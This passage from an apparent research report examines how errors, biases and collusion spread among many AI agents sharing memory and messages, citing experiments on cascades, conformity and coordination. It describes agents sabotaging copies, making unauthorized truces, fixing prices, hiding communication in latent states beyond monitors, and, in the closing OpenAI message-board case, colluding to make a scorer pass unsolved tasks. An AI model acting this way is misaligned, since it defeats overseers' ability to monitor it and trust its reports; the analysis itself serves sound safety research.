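Copies of one model would do worse than the figures in the table, because their checks are not independent. Suppose they all catch the same 80% of errors and all miss the other 20%. After four rounds, a false entry has no descendants if it is the kind they catch and 120 if it is the kind they miss. The average is 24, compared with 1.3 for independent checks.

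An error can also return after someone deletes the entry that introduced it. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how this could happen. An agent follows a bad rule, and the record of its actions goes into memory. Another agent later infers the same rule from that record, even if it never saw the original. Wang and colleagues found associations between earlier and later lessons that fit this explanation, but did not show that the earlier lessons caused the later ones.

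Some evidence suggests that false entries do not multiply rapidly. Li and colleagues repeated part of their experiment without letting the agents read the shared memory. With Claude Opus 5, the number of claims the agents proposed fell from 8.3 to 2.2 per run, but the number of false claims that entered the memory barely changed, from 28 to 27 over 60 runs. The false claims came mainly from the material the researchers supplied, and reading the memory mostly made agents repeat claims. However, six rounds of work on invented facts are a weak test of long research projects, where each result builds on the last.

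### What tracing and rollback require

To remove an error completely, a laboratory would need to do four things:

- record which earlier entries each new entry depends on
- follow those links to every descendant and suspend it
- restore any descendant that has enough support without the false entry
- reverse or flag actions that agents took because of the error, such as changes to code outside the memory

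In *MemTX*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a memory system that, when someone retracts an entry, revokes the conclusions that rest on it and sets aside affected summaries until agents can rebuild them from other sources. The system also marks reversible actions for reversal and lists irreversible ones. An automated check of 5.5 million possible states of a small version found no case in which an item recorded as depending on a retracted entry stayed active.

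That guarantee covers only recorded links. In the same group's benchmark, agents running on Qwen never declared that a claim depended on the shared memory. A system could instead log everything in an agent's context, but then a retraction would suspend many entries that the false one never influenced. *Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (2026) proposes suspending every descendant first, then re-deriving those that other evidence can support. In the example above, this could mean reconsidering 120 results to correct one.

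### When a bad memory is worse than none

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *When Memory Lies*, tested outdated entries in a simple game in which an agent must cross an eight-by-eight grid of ice without stepping into a hole. The memory listed every square as safe or dangerous. They then changed about 14% of the squares and showed the agent the current map. The table gives the share of 250 attempts in which the agent fell into a hole. The last column shows the results when the model first removed entries it judged to conflict with the map.

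| Model | No memory | Outdated memory | Memory checked against the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 74.4% | 31.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.0% | 49.6% | 31.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.6% | 21.6% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 8.0% | 12.0% | 10.0% |

GPT-4o often walked into a hole in the ice that was visible on the map because its outdated memory described the square as safe. The harm varied greatly between models, and in a version where the ice changed during the crossing, GLM-5.1 did slightly better with outdated memory than with none. The agents could always see the whole map, so a correct memory gave them no new information. The experiment therefore measures how much harm outdated entries can do, but not whether a memory with some outdated entries is worth having.

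In tests where memory could help, even flawed lessons usually did more good than harm. Wang and colleagues had three models learn from their own attempts at household, shopping and science tasks. Across the nine combinations of model and task, the average success rate was 40.6% without memory, 49.0% with stored lessons and 53.5% with raw records of past attempts. It reached 59.9% when agents derived new guidance from the raw records for each task and discarded it afterwards.

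Keeping that guidance made the agents worse. On the household tasks, Llama 4 Scout solved 54.7% when it discarded its guidance and 26.7% when it kept it, while Qwen3-Coder-Next solved 96.0% and 92.7%. The gap was largest for the weaker model, which probably drew worse conclusions. Stored lessons can therefore be better than no memory, as they were in ReasoningBank, and still be worse than the evidence agents drew them from.

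Converting records into skills can also make harmful content harder to detect. In *SkillJack*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) fed 65 records of harmful actions, disguised as routine work, to a system that turns agents' past work into reusable skills. A model acting as a safety judge flagged 98.5% of the original records but only 11.4% of the resulting skills. With a second system, the rate fell from 100% to 44%.

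Ying and colleagues then deleted the original records and repeated 25 tasks. Agents selected a harmful skill in ten of the tasks before the deletion and in eight afterward. The skills were stored in a separate library, so there was no reason to expect that deleting the records would remove them. These figures come from one model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, and count skills that automated checks flagged as harmful, not harm in live systems.

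Agents can also drift without any attacker as they learn from their own records. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) describes models that never behaved unsafely in a test without memory but did when they could draw on past successes and failures. Some followed simple rules associated with high success in the past. A research agent might similarly learn from its records that a shortcut raises the score, and use it where the score no longer measures progress.

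A bias can pass through memory even when every record is accurate. In *Memory Contagion*, Liu (2026) used an evaluator that preferred long answers to choose which answers to store. Later agents running on an older DeepSeek model picked up the bias, but those on DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not. A bias toward citing authorities did not spread in any of 15 controlled runs. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, summarizes the study as finding that evaluator bias passes to future agents and that no level of contamination is safe. That summary omits the unaffected models, so people can also drop a finding's conditions when they summarize it.

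### Whether a common record makes errors easier to correct

The main reply to these worries is that a shared memory lets agents find and fix an error in one place. If a thousand agents kept private notes, someone would have to correct a thousand copies. With a shared memory, one agent can discover the error, post the evidence and save all the others from repeating it. Having more readers also makes it more likely that someone notices an error, although copies of one model may all miss the same one.

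Posting a correction helps most while false entries are few, before agents have copied the error into many others. In Li and colleagues' experiment, adding a true claim beside a single false one cut the share of answers that gave only the false version from about 98% to 15%, though many other answers mentioned both versions. When the true claim appeared beside three or more false ones, 42% of answers gave only a false version.

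Agents also have to see the correction. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) tested pairs of GPT-6 Astra agents with a common store. When the instructions told the agents to check the store again, 196 of 200 read it after their partner had written something. Without that instruction, none did, although the partner had written an entry in 53 cases. In 25 of these the agent had already submitted its work, and in the other 28 it never looked again. The entries were ordinary messages, not corrections, but a correction would have to reach working agents in the same way.

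An agent may not use the correct entry even when its memory system retrieves it. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), one memory system retrieved the correct, current value in 55 difficult cases, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them.

A shared memory is likely to do more good than harm when errors are easy to test, as with a faulty measurement that takes five minutes to repeat, and when entries keep their evidence and links and agents check for corrections while they work. False entries are likely to persist when a test takes too many resources to repeat, when all the copies find the false entry plausible, or when agents build on entries faster than anyone checks them. A mistaken conclusion from a single training run lasting months could meet all three conditions.

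### What the defenses cost

The easiest defense is to record more with each entry. *PhyAgentOS* (2026) describes a system for robots that stores each successful method with its source, measured performance and conditions of use. For failures, it also records whether anyone verified the proposed correction. AREAL-RSI's findings have a similar structure. Longer entries take up more of an agent's limited context, but they let later agents judge whether a result applies to their own case.

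Laboratories could also use the recorded sources to decide what enters the memory. Li and colleagues tested a rule that accepted only fresh, uncontradicted claims from sources labeled as authoritative. It kept out 84% to 88% of false claims, but also 52% to 87% of true ones. When a reworded copy of a false claim carried an authoritative label, readers repeated it 70% of the time.

Requiring two independent sources was worse. It admitted a smaller share of true claims than of false ones, because agents' true claims often had only one source. Even a version with exact information about which sources had copied each other admitted 95% of the false claims that had a separate second source. Tracing a claim's source can reveal repetition, but it does not establish that the claim is true.

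Re-testing can expose a false entry, but it uses computing time. Agents that rerun the original code may also repeat the original bug, so the test should use new code where possible. A laboratory cannot re-test everything, but it could start with the entries that have the most descendants, where an error would do the most damage. Checking an entry against present conditions often takes less work than repeating an experiment. This check removed most of the harm for GPT-4o in Sun and Zhang's game, but it depended on reading the map correctly. When the researchers supplied the map as an image, GLM-5.1 missed nearly all the outdated entries.

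Expiry dates remove false entries without anyone having to find the error, but they also remove correct results. Wang and colleagues tested a gentler version in which older feedback gradually counted for less when agents chose how to use their records. The success rate on household tasks was 88.7% with no discount, 96.0% when feedback lost half its weight after about 350 later entries, and 87.3% when it lost half after about 70. Expiry probably suits facts about software and equipment better than mathematical results, which do not go out of date.

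Separate stores limit how far an error can spread. A laboratory could hold new entries in a staging area until a second agent has tested them, though this would also delay good findings. It could also keep raw records in their own store and screen them before agents derive lessons and skills from them. In Ying and colleagues' experiment, a safety review of the finished skills blocked only 9% of the harmful ones.

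If the agents were divided into ten equal groups, each with its own memory, a false entry would reach at most a tenth of them unless someone passed it on. A result that two groups found separately would also be better evidence than one that agents repeated within a group. But each group would have to rediscover what the others already knew, and all ten would still make the mistakes that come from their common weights.

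## What fast communication adds, and how false claims spread

A message can lead a whole group of agents to act on a new result within minutes, whether or not the result is correct. A result stored in shared memory spreads only as agents look it up.

### Three kinds of speed

The phrase "machine-speed communication" covers three abilities. Agents think and write faster than people, a laboratory can hand one agent's whole context to another, and models can pass each other internal states instead of words.

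Faster writing shortens the wait between finishing one experiment and planning the next. At ten words a second, an agent writes a 600-word report in a minute. Other agents read it much faster, because a model processes all the words of a message in parallel but writes one token at a time. Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, timed two small models exchanging text. The first took 1.3 seconds to write 80 tokens, while the second read 332 tokens in 0.03 seconds. Agents could report, read and replan several times in the hour that a human team might spend on one meeting.

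A scientist who joins a project may need weeks to learn what the others have tried. A new AI instance can avoid most of this delay by receiving another agent's full context, including its code, logs and earlier reasoning. Because the two have the same weights, the new instance can continue where the first one left off. If an agent reaches a point with five promising next steps, the laboratory can fork it into five copies and try all five steps at once, without briefing or training the copies.

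Explaining a task to another agent in a message saves less time than forking. Anthropic notes that passing on context takes an agent about as much effort as acting on it, so an agent may finish a small job sooner than it can describe the job to another. Forking avoids the description because each copy already has the original agent's context, but the copies also inherit its mistakes. If the original agent misread a log, every copy starts from the same misreading.

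### Exchanging internal states instead of words

When one model sends text to another, it turns its internal activity into words, and the receiving model turns the words back into internal activity. This takes time and loses detail. Two research groups have built systems that let models communicate without converting to words.

In *Recursive Multi-Agent Systems*, Zou, Pan and colleagues (2026) connected agents in a loop. In one arrangement, a planner, a critic and a solver take turns on a problem. Each produces a series of hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model would normally use to choose its next word. A small trained network converts them into input for the next agent. The solver's hidden states then go back to the planner for another round, and the solver writes an answer only after the last round. The language models' own weights stay fixed.

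With one round, this system, RecursiveMAS, was 1.2 times as fast as the same loop using text and used 35% fewer tokens. With three rounds, it was 2.4 times as fast and used 76% fewer tokens. Across six tests, its accuracy was on average 5.7 percentage points (8.3%) higher than that of the best alternative. Further rounds also helped it more than they helped the text version. On a set of competition mathematics problems, going from one round to three raised its score from 80.0% to 86.7%, and the text version's from 71.3% to 73.3%.

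Cache-to-Cache uses a different internal record, the cache where a model stores intermediate results for every token it reads so that it doesn't have to compute them again. A trained network merges the cache of one model, the sharer, into the cache of another, the receiver. Receivers were 3.1 to 5.4 percentage points more accurate than with text messages, depending on the sharer, and answered about 2.5 times as fast on average. In the timing test above, merging the caches took 0.09 seconds, compared with 1.3 seconds for writing a message.

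Much of the gain remained when the sharer was a copy of the receiver rather than a different model. On four tests, a receiver that Fu and colleagues had trained further on its own averaged 41.5%. It averaged 46.4% with a copy of itself as the sharer and 48.0% with a different model. Both copies had read the same question, so the sharer had no new information to pass on, and the improvement with a copy probably came from the extra processing. Research agents usually have different contexts and so more information to exchange, but this experiment does not measure how much they would gain.

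Both systems used models with at most 14 billion weights, and nobody knows whether the gains would be as large for the models that do AI research. The exchange might be easier to set up between copies of one large model, since their caches already have the same format. Fu and colleagues note that existing systems reuse a model's cache when several requests involve the same document. A forked agent could likewise start from a saved cache instead of reprocessing its predecessor's context.

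Faster exchange speeds up only the part of a research cycle that agents spend on reasoning and messages. In the AutoScientists experiments with one GPU, a cycle took 9.7 minutes, including five minutes of training. If the other 4.7 minutes went 2.4 times as fast, the cycle would take about 7 minutes, only 1.4 times as fast as before. When a training run lasts a week, saving a few minutes on each report makes almost no difference.

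These faster methods prevent people from reading what the agents tell each other. In RecursiveMAS, the planner and the critic never write anything, so a person who finds a mistake in the final answer cannot see which of them introduced it. Fu and colleagues found cases where the sharer's faulty understanding led the receiver to a wrong answer. With text, a reviewer could have found the false statement, quoted it and warned other agents about it. Fu and colleagues list limited exposure of content as a possible privacy benefit, but this would also hide content from a laboratory's own monitors.

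A laboratory could train another model to translate the internal states into text. Translating every message would use up some of the computing saved, and people would have to trust that the translation left nothing out. Reid and colleagues list communication that gradually becomes unreadable to humans among the failures that could undermine oversight of agents. If long experiments are the main thing slowing the agents down, faster communication would help too little to justify giving up readable messages.

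### How a group can settle on the wrong answer

Even when agents exchange plain text, a false claim can spread among them while each behaves reasonably. A cascade is the spread of a claim from agent to agent, each accepting it because others did. The economists Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch introduced the standard model in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades* (1992), showing that it can be rational to follow the people who decided earlier and disregard one's own information.

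Suppose agents decide one after another whether a new training method is better than the old one. Before any tests, both answers are equally likely. Each agent runs its own test, which gives the right answer two times in three. The agents announce their verdicts but not their test results.

1. The first agent has only its own test, so it announces whatever the test indicated.
2. The second agent can infer the first agent's result from its verdict. If its own test agrees, it announces the same verdict. If its test disagrees, the evidence is evenly balanced and it tosses a coin.
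3. If the first two verdicts agree, the third agent repeats them even when its own test points the other way. If they differ, they cancel out, and the third agent is in the same position as the first.

If the first two agents both favor the new method, the third will endorse it whatever its own test shows. The first verdict raises the odds that the new method is better to 2 to 1. The second is weaker evidence because it may have come from a coin toss, so it multiplies the odds by only 1.25, to 2.5 to 1. A contrary test would halve the odds to 1.25 to 1, which still leaves a 56% chance that the new method is better. Because the third agent would endorse the method either way, later agents learn nothing about its test from its verdict. The fourth agent therefore faces the same odds and makes the same choice, as does every agent after it.

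The first pair of agents are both right with a probability of 5/9 and both wrong with a probability of 2/9. They split with a probability of 2/9, in which case the next pair starts afresh. The chance that the group ends up wrong is therefore

(2/9) ÷ (5/9 + 2/9) = 2/7, or about 29%.

That is barely better than the 33% error rate of one agent working alone. On average, a cascade starts after fewer than three agents have decided, and adding thousands more does not help because their tests never influence anyone. If the agents published their test results, the group could follow the majority of the results, and its error rate would fall as more agents joined.

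| Number of agents | Chance that the last agent is wrong, seeing only verdicts | Chance that the majority of all tests is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 9 | 29% | 14% |
| 25 | 29% | 4% |
| 101 | 29% | 0.03% |

More reliable tests make a wrong cascade less likely, but the group still wastes evidence. Even if each test is right 90% of the time, the group settles on the wrong answer about 6% of the time. The survey *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) explains that people who can see all the earlier evidence eventually reach the right answer, while people who see only actions often do not. *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Interpretable Models and Social Learning* (2024) proves a related result for language-model agents. Under its assumptions, agents that learn from one another's actions all end up taking the same action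 after a finite time, regardless of their private observations.

In Zollman's model, researchers settled on the worse treatment because they stopped testing the better one. In a cascade, every agent can keep testing, but the others never see the results, so the remedy is for agents to send their evidence along with their conclusions.

A laboratory can also have 25 copies test a claim at once and reveal the results together, an option that people who decide in sequence lack. This takes 25 times the computing of one test but hardly any more time. But it does not protect against a blind spot that the copies share.

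### A claim that triples every minute

The cascade model describes the order in which agents decide but not how long they take. Suppose one agent in a group of 10,000 starts out believing a false claim, and each convinced agent convinces two more per minute. The number of convinced agents then triples every minute.

| Minutes | Convinced agents if each convinces two more per minute | Convinced agents if each convinces one more per minute |
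|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 8 |
| 6 | 729 | 64 |
| 9 | everyone (19,683 without the limit) | 512 |
| 14 | everyone | everyone (16,384 without the limit) |

In practice the spread would slow near the end, because most of the agents that hear the claim would have accepted it already, but the claim would still reach nearly all the agents in about ten minutes. A person who checked their messages once an hour would probably find it only after it had spread. Someone would have to notice the claim within about four minutes to catch it while fewer than a hundred agents held it. Making the agents half as easy to convince would delay the spread by only about five minutes, which helps little if the next human check is an hour away.

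People cannot solve this by reading everything. Ten thousand agents each writing ten words a second produce 100,000 words a second. Even if only 1% of those words were in messages, a laboratory would need about 250 people reading continuously at four words a second to read them all. Reid and colleagues describe this kind of failure as oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene.

The rate of two per minute is only an illustration. A claim posted on a forum that every agent reads could spread faster, while one that agents test before accepting could spread much more slowly or not at all. Researchers can measure how easily agents accept each other's claims.

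### Whether language models follow each other

In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026), 23 open models answered questions alone and then again after reading answers that the researchers had scripted and attributed to other models. The questions came from MMLU (a broad multiple-choice test), GPQA (a test of difficult science) and SimpleQA (a test of isolated facts). The table shows the share of initially correct answers that the models changed to the scripted wrong answer.

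| What the peers answered | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One peer, wrong | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| A wrong majority and one correct dissenter | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four peers, all wrong in the same way | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |

The models yielded most on questions where they could not check the answer. At the rates for a single wrong peer, an agent would have to message 5 to 18 others a minute to convince two of them, which is easy for software. Some of the original answers were lucky guesses, though, and a model gives those up readily. When Hussain and Nielbo counted only answers that a model had kept after hearing from one wrong peer, a unanimous group still overturned 14.7% of them on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA.

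More accurate models conformed less on the two multiple-choice tests, while model size made no difference. Peers who claimed to be certain were less persuasive than peers who only stated an answer, and peers who gave a one-line reason were slightly more persuasive on average. The models responded more to what seemed to be evidence than to confidence, but a false claim can also come with a plausible reason.

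*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment in which influence could build up from agent to agent. It adapted a well-known study in which people downloaded unfamiliar songs from separate online markets. For each of 13 models, one population of agents read song titles and lyrics and made recommendations independently. Sixteen other populations, each with 720 agents, could also see how many recommendations each song had received so far. In half of these, the most recommended songs appeared at the top of the list.

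When songs were listed in order of popularity, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later success better than its appeal to independent agents did, in all 13 models. In 15 of 16 markets in the original study, people's choices moved back over time toward the songs with the most independent appeal. The language models' choices did not consistently move back in this way, and with ranked lists the average change was close to zero.

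Models with higher scores on a general capability index herded less, and GPT-5 strayed from independent judgment about as much as people did. Current models are more capable than any of those tested, so they may herd even less. But Hashemi and colleagues found that models less prone to herding did not reliably correct themselves. The comparison with people is loose because people listened to the songs while the models read lyrics. Taste in songs also has no right answer, so the experiment shows that early choices can steer a group, but not how often they would lead a research team into error.

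### How the shape of the network matters

In *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Han, Tan and colleagues (2026) had groups of seven agents judge whether 448 claims checked by the fact-checking site Snopes were true. The agents exchanged verdicts, confidence levels and short justifications for up to ten rounds, stopping early if they all agreed. The researchers varied how many neighbors each agent could see, from two in a ring to all six others. The results below are for GPT-4o agents that gave their own view three times the weight of any one neighbor's.

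| Neighbors each agent could see | Rounds until agreement | Share of claims judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.1 | 79% |
| 3 | 4.7 | 82% |
| 4 | 4.1 | 83% |
| 5 | 3.5 | 84% |
| 6 | 3.4 | 85% |

Groups with more links between members agreed faster and, if anything, judged more accurately. The differences in accuracy were small compared with the uncertainty in the results, although fully connected groups also did better than sparse rings with the two other models tested. However, densely connected groups whose members relied less on their own judgment were more often wrong with high confidence. A person who reviewed only low-confidence answers would miss those errors.

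Han and colleagues also tested groups in which one central agent read the others' reports and decided alone. The result depended mainly on the central agent's ability. The central agent also agreed more often with agents built on its own model. A central GPT-3.5 agent agreed with 81% of the verdicts from other GPT-3.5 agents and 69% of those from GPT-4o agents, although the GPT-4o agents were right more often. If a laboratory adds different models to get independent opinions, a coordinator built on the laboratory's main model may discount those opinions.

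In most of these tests, a formula combined each agent's verdict with its neighbors' verdicts, so the agents did not freely decide how much to trust each other. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how network shape affects such a formula than of how research agents would behave on their own.

### Lying informants and hidden facts

In August 2026, Anthropic published two tests of how well Claude models judge what other agents tell them. In the first, an agent had to make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it could not observe. It relied on four scripted scouts whose reports partly overlapped. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent that any scout might be unreliable. The agent could still identify the liar, because false reports would eventually contradict honest ones.

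As the scout lied more often, Claude Mythos 5 kept choosing the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to as low as 62%. Newer models generally did better in all four scenarios Anthropic tried. A research agent with a broken measuring script would look much like the lying scout, since it would repeatedly report results that conflicted with other agents' results. The other agents could detect it only if someone had arranged for the agents' work to overlap.

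In the second test, four agents had to choose between two options, for example in hiring or buying property. The facts known to all four favored the worse option, but each agent also knew facts the others didn't, and together these favored the better one. The agents discussed the choice and then voted. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups of the other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time, below the 50% expected from choosing at random.

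A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, even with the weaker models, so the groups failed because of poor communication rather than poor reasoning. Agents either did not mention their private facts or stopped pressing them once the group seemed to agree. Researchers have long observed the same pattern in human groups, whose discussions tend to return to what everyone already knows.

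Making agents more skeptical of what they hear would help with the problem in the first test but make the second problem worse. Suppose a lone agent contradicts its group in 100 cases and is right in half of them, but the others cannot tell which half. If they accept 80% of its claims, they adopt 40 errors and miss 10 corrections. If they accept only 20%, they adopt 10 errors and miss 40 corrections, so they make 50 mistakes either way.

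Hussain and Nielbo found this trade-off in practice when they tested five instructions meant to stop models from following wrong peers. The strongest, which asked models to reflect before answering, made them keep 7.9 percentage points more of their correct answers on MMLU, but also made them accept 15.3 points fewer corrections from peers who were right. Another instruction, written to avoid favoring either side, had the same fault.

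The sixth method, having models work through a problem step by step before answering, improved both figures in subjects such as mathematics and physics. Models kept 7.2 points more of their correct answers and accepted 9.6 points more corrections. Neither figure changed significantly in subjects that mostly test recall. Working out an answer gives a model evidence independent of its peers, whereas telling it to be firm or open-minded only changes how much weight it gives them. For research agents, the equivalent is to rerun a test or check a proof before taking a side.

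Human institutions also help people decide whom to believe. Anthropic gives reputation, courts and peer review as examples, and points out that agents start with no reputation to lose and no colleagues who remember them. A laboratory could record how often each agent's reports held up. If the agents were copies of one model, this record would reveal problems with a particular agent's tools or context, but not a weakness in the weights they all share.

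### Whether corrections travel as fast as errors

Fast communication spreads corrections as well as errors, but someone has to discover the error first, and faster messages do not necessarily speed up that discovery. Suppose a person finds the false claim an hour after it appears, and the correction then spreads as fast as the claim did. The 10,000 agents will each have worked with the claim for about an hour, or about 10,000 hours in total. If each convinced agent had convinced two others per hour instead of per minute, only three agents would have held the claim when the correction appeared.

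Fast communication is an advantage when agents can quickly check a claim themselves. If an agent starts a five-minute test as soon as the claim appears, 243 agents will hold the claim by the time the result arrives, and a correction can reach them all within minutes. If the test takes a week, the whole group will have been building on the claim for days before the result arrives.

A correction also works only if the model receiving it accepts it. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, showed four small models the answers of six simulated peers. The models abandoned 15.6% of their correct answers when the peers disagreed with each other and 62.9% when all six gave the same wrong answer. The share of wrong answers that they corrected rose only from 32.7% to 51.5% when all six peers were right.

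This comparison exaggerates the difference. In the mixed groups, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. Unanimous correct peers therefore raised the votes for the right answer, which already led, from three to six, while unanimous wrong peers raised the votes for one wrong answer from at most one to six. Qu and colleagues also acknowledge that the questions models got wrong at first were probably harder. Hussain and Nielbo found the opposite pattern on MMLU, where unanimous correct peers persuaded models to fix 60% of their wrong answers and unanimous wrong peers overturned 23% of their correct ones.

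Models evidently accept a correction when everyone around them supports it. But a new correction usually comes from one agent, after many others have accepted the error. When Hussain and Nielbo added one correct dissenter to a wrong majority, models still adopted the wrong answer on MMLU about two thirds as often as when the group was unanimously wrong. On the other two tests, they did so more than three quarters as often.

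In theory, a single correction should break a cascade. The odds in the earlier example never rise above 2.5 to 1, however many agents join, because every verdict after the second adds no information. One published contrary test lowers the odds to 1.25 to 1, and the next agent's verdict then depends on its own test. This is why Bikhchandani and colleagues call cascades fragile.

That argument requires agents to know which endorsements are based on tests and which are copied from other agents. An agent that sees 500 endorsements and one objection may treat them as 500 findings against one. The song experiment displayed running totals of this kind, which may be one reason its populations did not correct themselves.

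A laboratory could give retractions an official label so that agents take them more seriously. Qu and colleagues found that labels such as "team leader" sway models about equally whether the labeled answer is right or wrong. When the number of labeled peers rose from one to five, models switched to those peers' answer more often, by about 30 percentage points when it was correct and 28 when it was wrong. An official label would therefore help a mistaken retraction spread about as much as a sound one.

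A better approach is to label every message with whether its sender tested the claim or only read about it, and to link to any test. Agents could then count tests instead of endorsements, so one good experiment could correct an error no matter how many agents had repeated it. The software that runs the tests would have to add the labels, because an agent might mistakenly report that it had tested a claim it had only read.

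## When copies collude

An agent might also help another by reporting a test it never ran. If the agent that checks the report knowingly accepts the false report, making the checker more accurate will not solve the problem.

Collusion is deliberate coordination of this kind, aimed at a gain that developers or users did not intend. Agents that share findings as instructed are cooperating but not colluding. Agents that each cheat on their own are not colluding either, because they are not coordinating.

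### Telling collusion from correlated choice

A simple test is whether the behavior would stop if the agents could not observe one another. Suppose twenty copies all skip a slow safety check. If each copy decided this alone, isolating them would change nothing. This is correlated choice, and the fix is to use different models or different instructions. If they skip the check because they have seen that others do and that no reviewer objects, isolation should stop it.

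The test misses agents that coordinate by predicting each other. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1960 that two people who cannot communicate can still meet if both pick the most obvious place, now called a Schelling point. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) measured how well language models coordinate without communicating. They gave 16 models and a group of people open-ended prompts, such as to name a city. Some subjects were rewarded for any valid answer, some for matching an unseen partner's answer, and some for giving a different answer from their partner's.

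Copies of a model gave the same answer 72% of the time when matching was rewarded, compared with 31% for people. When differing was rewarded, copies still matched 27% of the time and people 4%. Copies also matched more often than people when neither was rewarded, so part of their agreement came from a shared tendency to pick the same answers. But agreement rose when matching was rewarded and fell when differing was, although no subject saw a partner's answer. To detect this kind of coordination, a laboratory has to vary what agents gain by agreeing as well as what they can see.

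*Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment* (2025) distinguishes explicit collusion, in which agents exchange information, from implicit collusion, in which they cooperate without communicating directly. *Colosseum* (2026) measures how far a group's actions depart from the objective its developers set, regardless of motive. That makes collusion easier to measure, but a group can also miss its objective through shared mistakes, so a laboratory would still need to find out whether the agents were responding to each other.

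### Why copies find each other easily

In *More than Independent*, Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026) built a game to measure how collusion grows with the number of copies. Each copy takes the same four-question quiz and has the answers to two of the questions in its private notes. The instructions forbid sharing answers or using anyone else's, and do not mention that the other players are copies. All players can write on a public wiki, but it has no search function or list of pages, so a copy can read a page only by typing its exact title. The answers are random numbers, so no model could know them from training.

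The collusion rate is the share of missing answers that a copy gets right after reading them on a page another copy wrote.

| Copies | Average of five models | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17% | 21% | 34% |
| 16 | 39% | 62% | 73% |
| 128 | 56% | 87% | 93% |

Larger groups collude more because a copy needs only one other copy to have posted the answer where it looks. If each of h copies that know the answer has a chance π of having posted it under that title, the chance that at least one has is

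1 − (1 − π)^h.

If π is 10%, one such copy gives a 10% chance and eight give a 57% chance. Real rates rise more slowly, partly because some copies look under titles that no other copy uses. Tan and colleagues used a fuller version of this formula to predict the collusion rate in groups of up to 16 copies from the behavior of pairs, usually to within about two percentage points.

In groups of 32 or more, most models colluded more than the formula predicted. Gemma did so because its copies followed the example of others. Copies that had read a page with 16 to 31 notes then posted their own answer 38% of the time, compared with 68% for those that had read one with 32 to 63 notes. When Tan and colleagues showed pairs a page from a 64-copy game, posting rose from 20% to 63%. A large group can therefore establish a convention that two copies would not have followed.

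Similar weights helped the copies pick the same title. The chance of a match was 64% for two Gemma copies and 30% for two Qwen copies, but only 5% for a Gemma copy and a Qwen copy. Groups that mixed the two models colluded less than the average of the single-model groups, weighted by each model's share of the mixed group. Mixing models thus makes this kind of coordination harder, though copies of the same model can still coordinate with each other.

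Some models obeyed the rule. Claude Opus 4.6 never colluded in groups of 16 while the rule was in place, but colluded in 55% of cases when Tan and colleagues removed it. More capable models did not collude more overall. The groups larger than 16 consisted mainly of open models with at most 32 billion weights, so we can't tell from this experiment how thousands of today's best models would behave.

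### Why sameness does not guarantee cooperation

Copies that reason alike may all make a choice that hurts the group. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting whatever the others do, but all do better if everyone cooperates than if everyone defects. Anthropic had agents play a repeated version in which they could talk to each other. They all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment, which sharply reduced their rewards. An agent that expects its copies to choose as it does has a reason to cooperate, because it cannot gain by being the only one to defect. These agents either did not recognize this reason or did not act on it.

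Copies can also have conflicting goals. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three instances of one model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Each soon assumed the others were obstructing it on purpose, and they began to sabotage each other's work. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most of the 120 runs per model ended with one agent shutting the others out or with no settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce.

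In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see whose version ran best, and the losers gave up the tasks their users had set. Such a truce does less damage than sabotage, but no user had agreed to it. Agents that are good at settling conflicts may also be good at making deals their users would reject.

Anthropic's pricing experiment gave agents a common interest. Three to eight agents bought a product at the same wholesale price and resold it, each trying to maximize its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public listings board.

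Identical prices alone do not prove collusion. Sellers with the same costs can arrive at the same price by undercutting each other until almost no profit is left. Hiding the listings would be a stronger test. If prices then fell, the agents had been using the listings to keep prices high. If prices stayed high, each agent had probably chosen a high price on its own. Anthropic does not report running this test. Research agents that share a results log could adjust to each other in the same way without exchanging messages, for example by all reporting against the same weak baseline.

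### The message board at OpenAI

The unauthorized message board that agents set up at OpenAI in July 2026 is the best-documented case of collusion outside a designed experiment. The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' private reasoning.

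OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a given software flaw. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but between July 8 and July 13 about 1,200 of them sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Together they tried to make the automated scorer pass them on tasks they could not solve.

The agents divided the work. One agent with a large computing budget took over the notes of an earlier agent that had the same task, then sent hundreds of assignments to others. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, 9 had received work that traced back to it.

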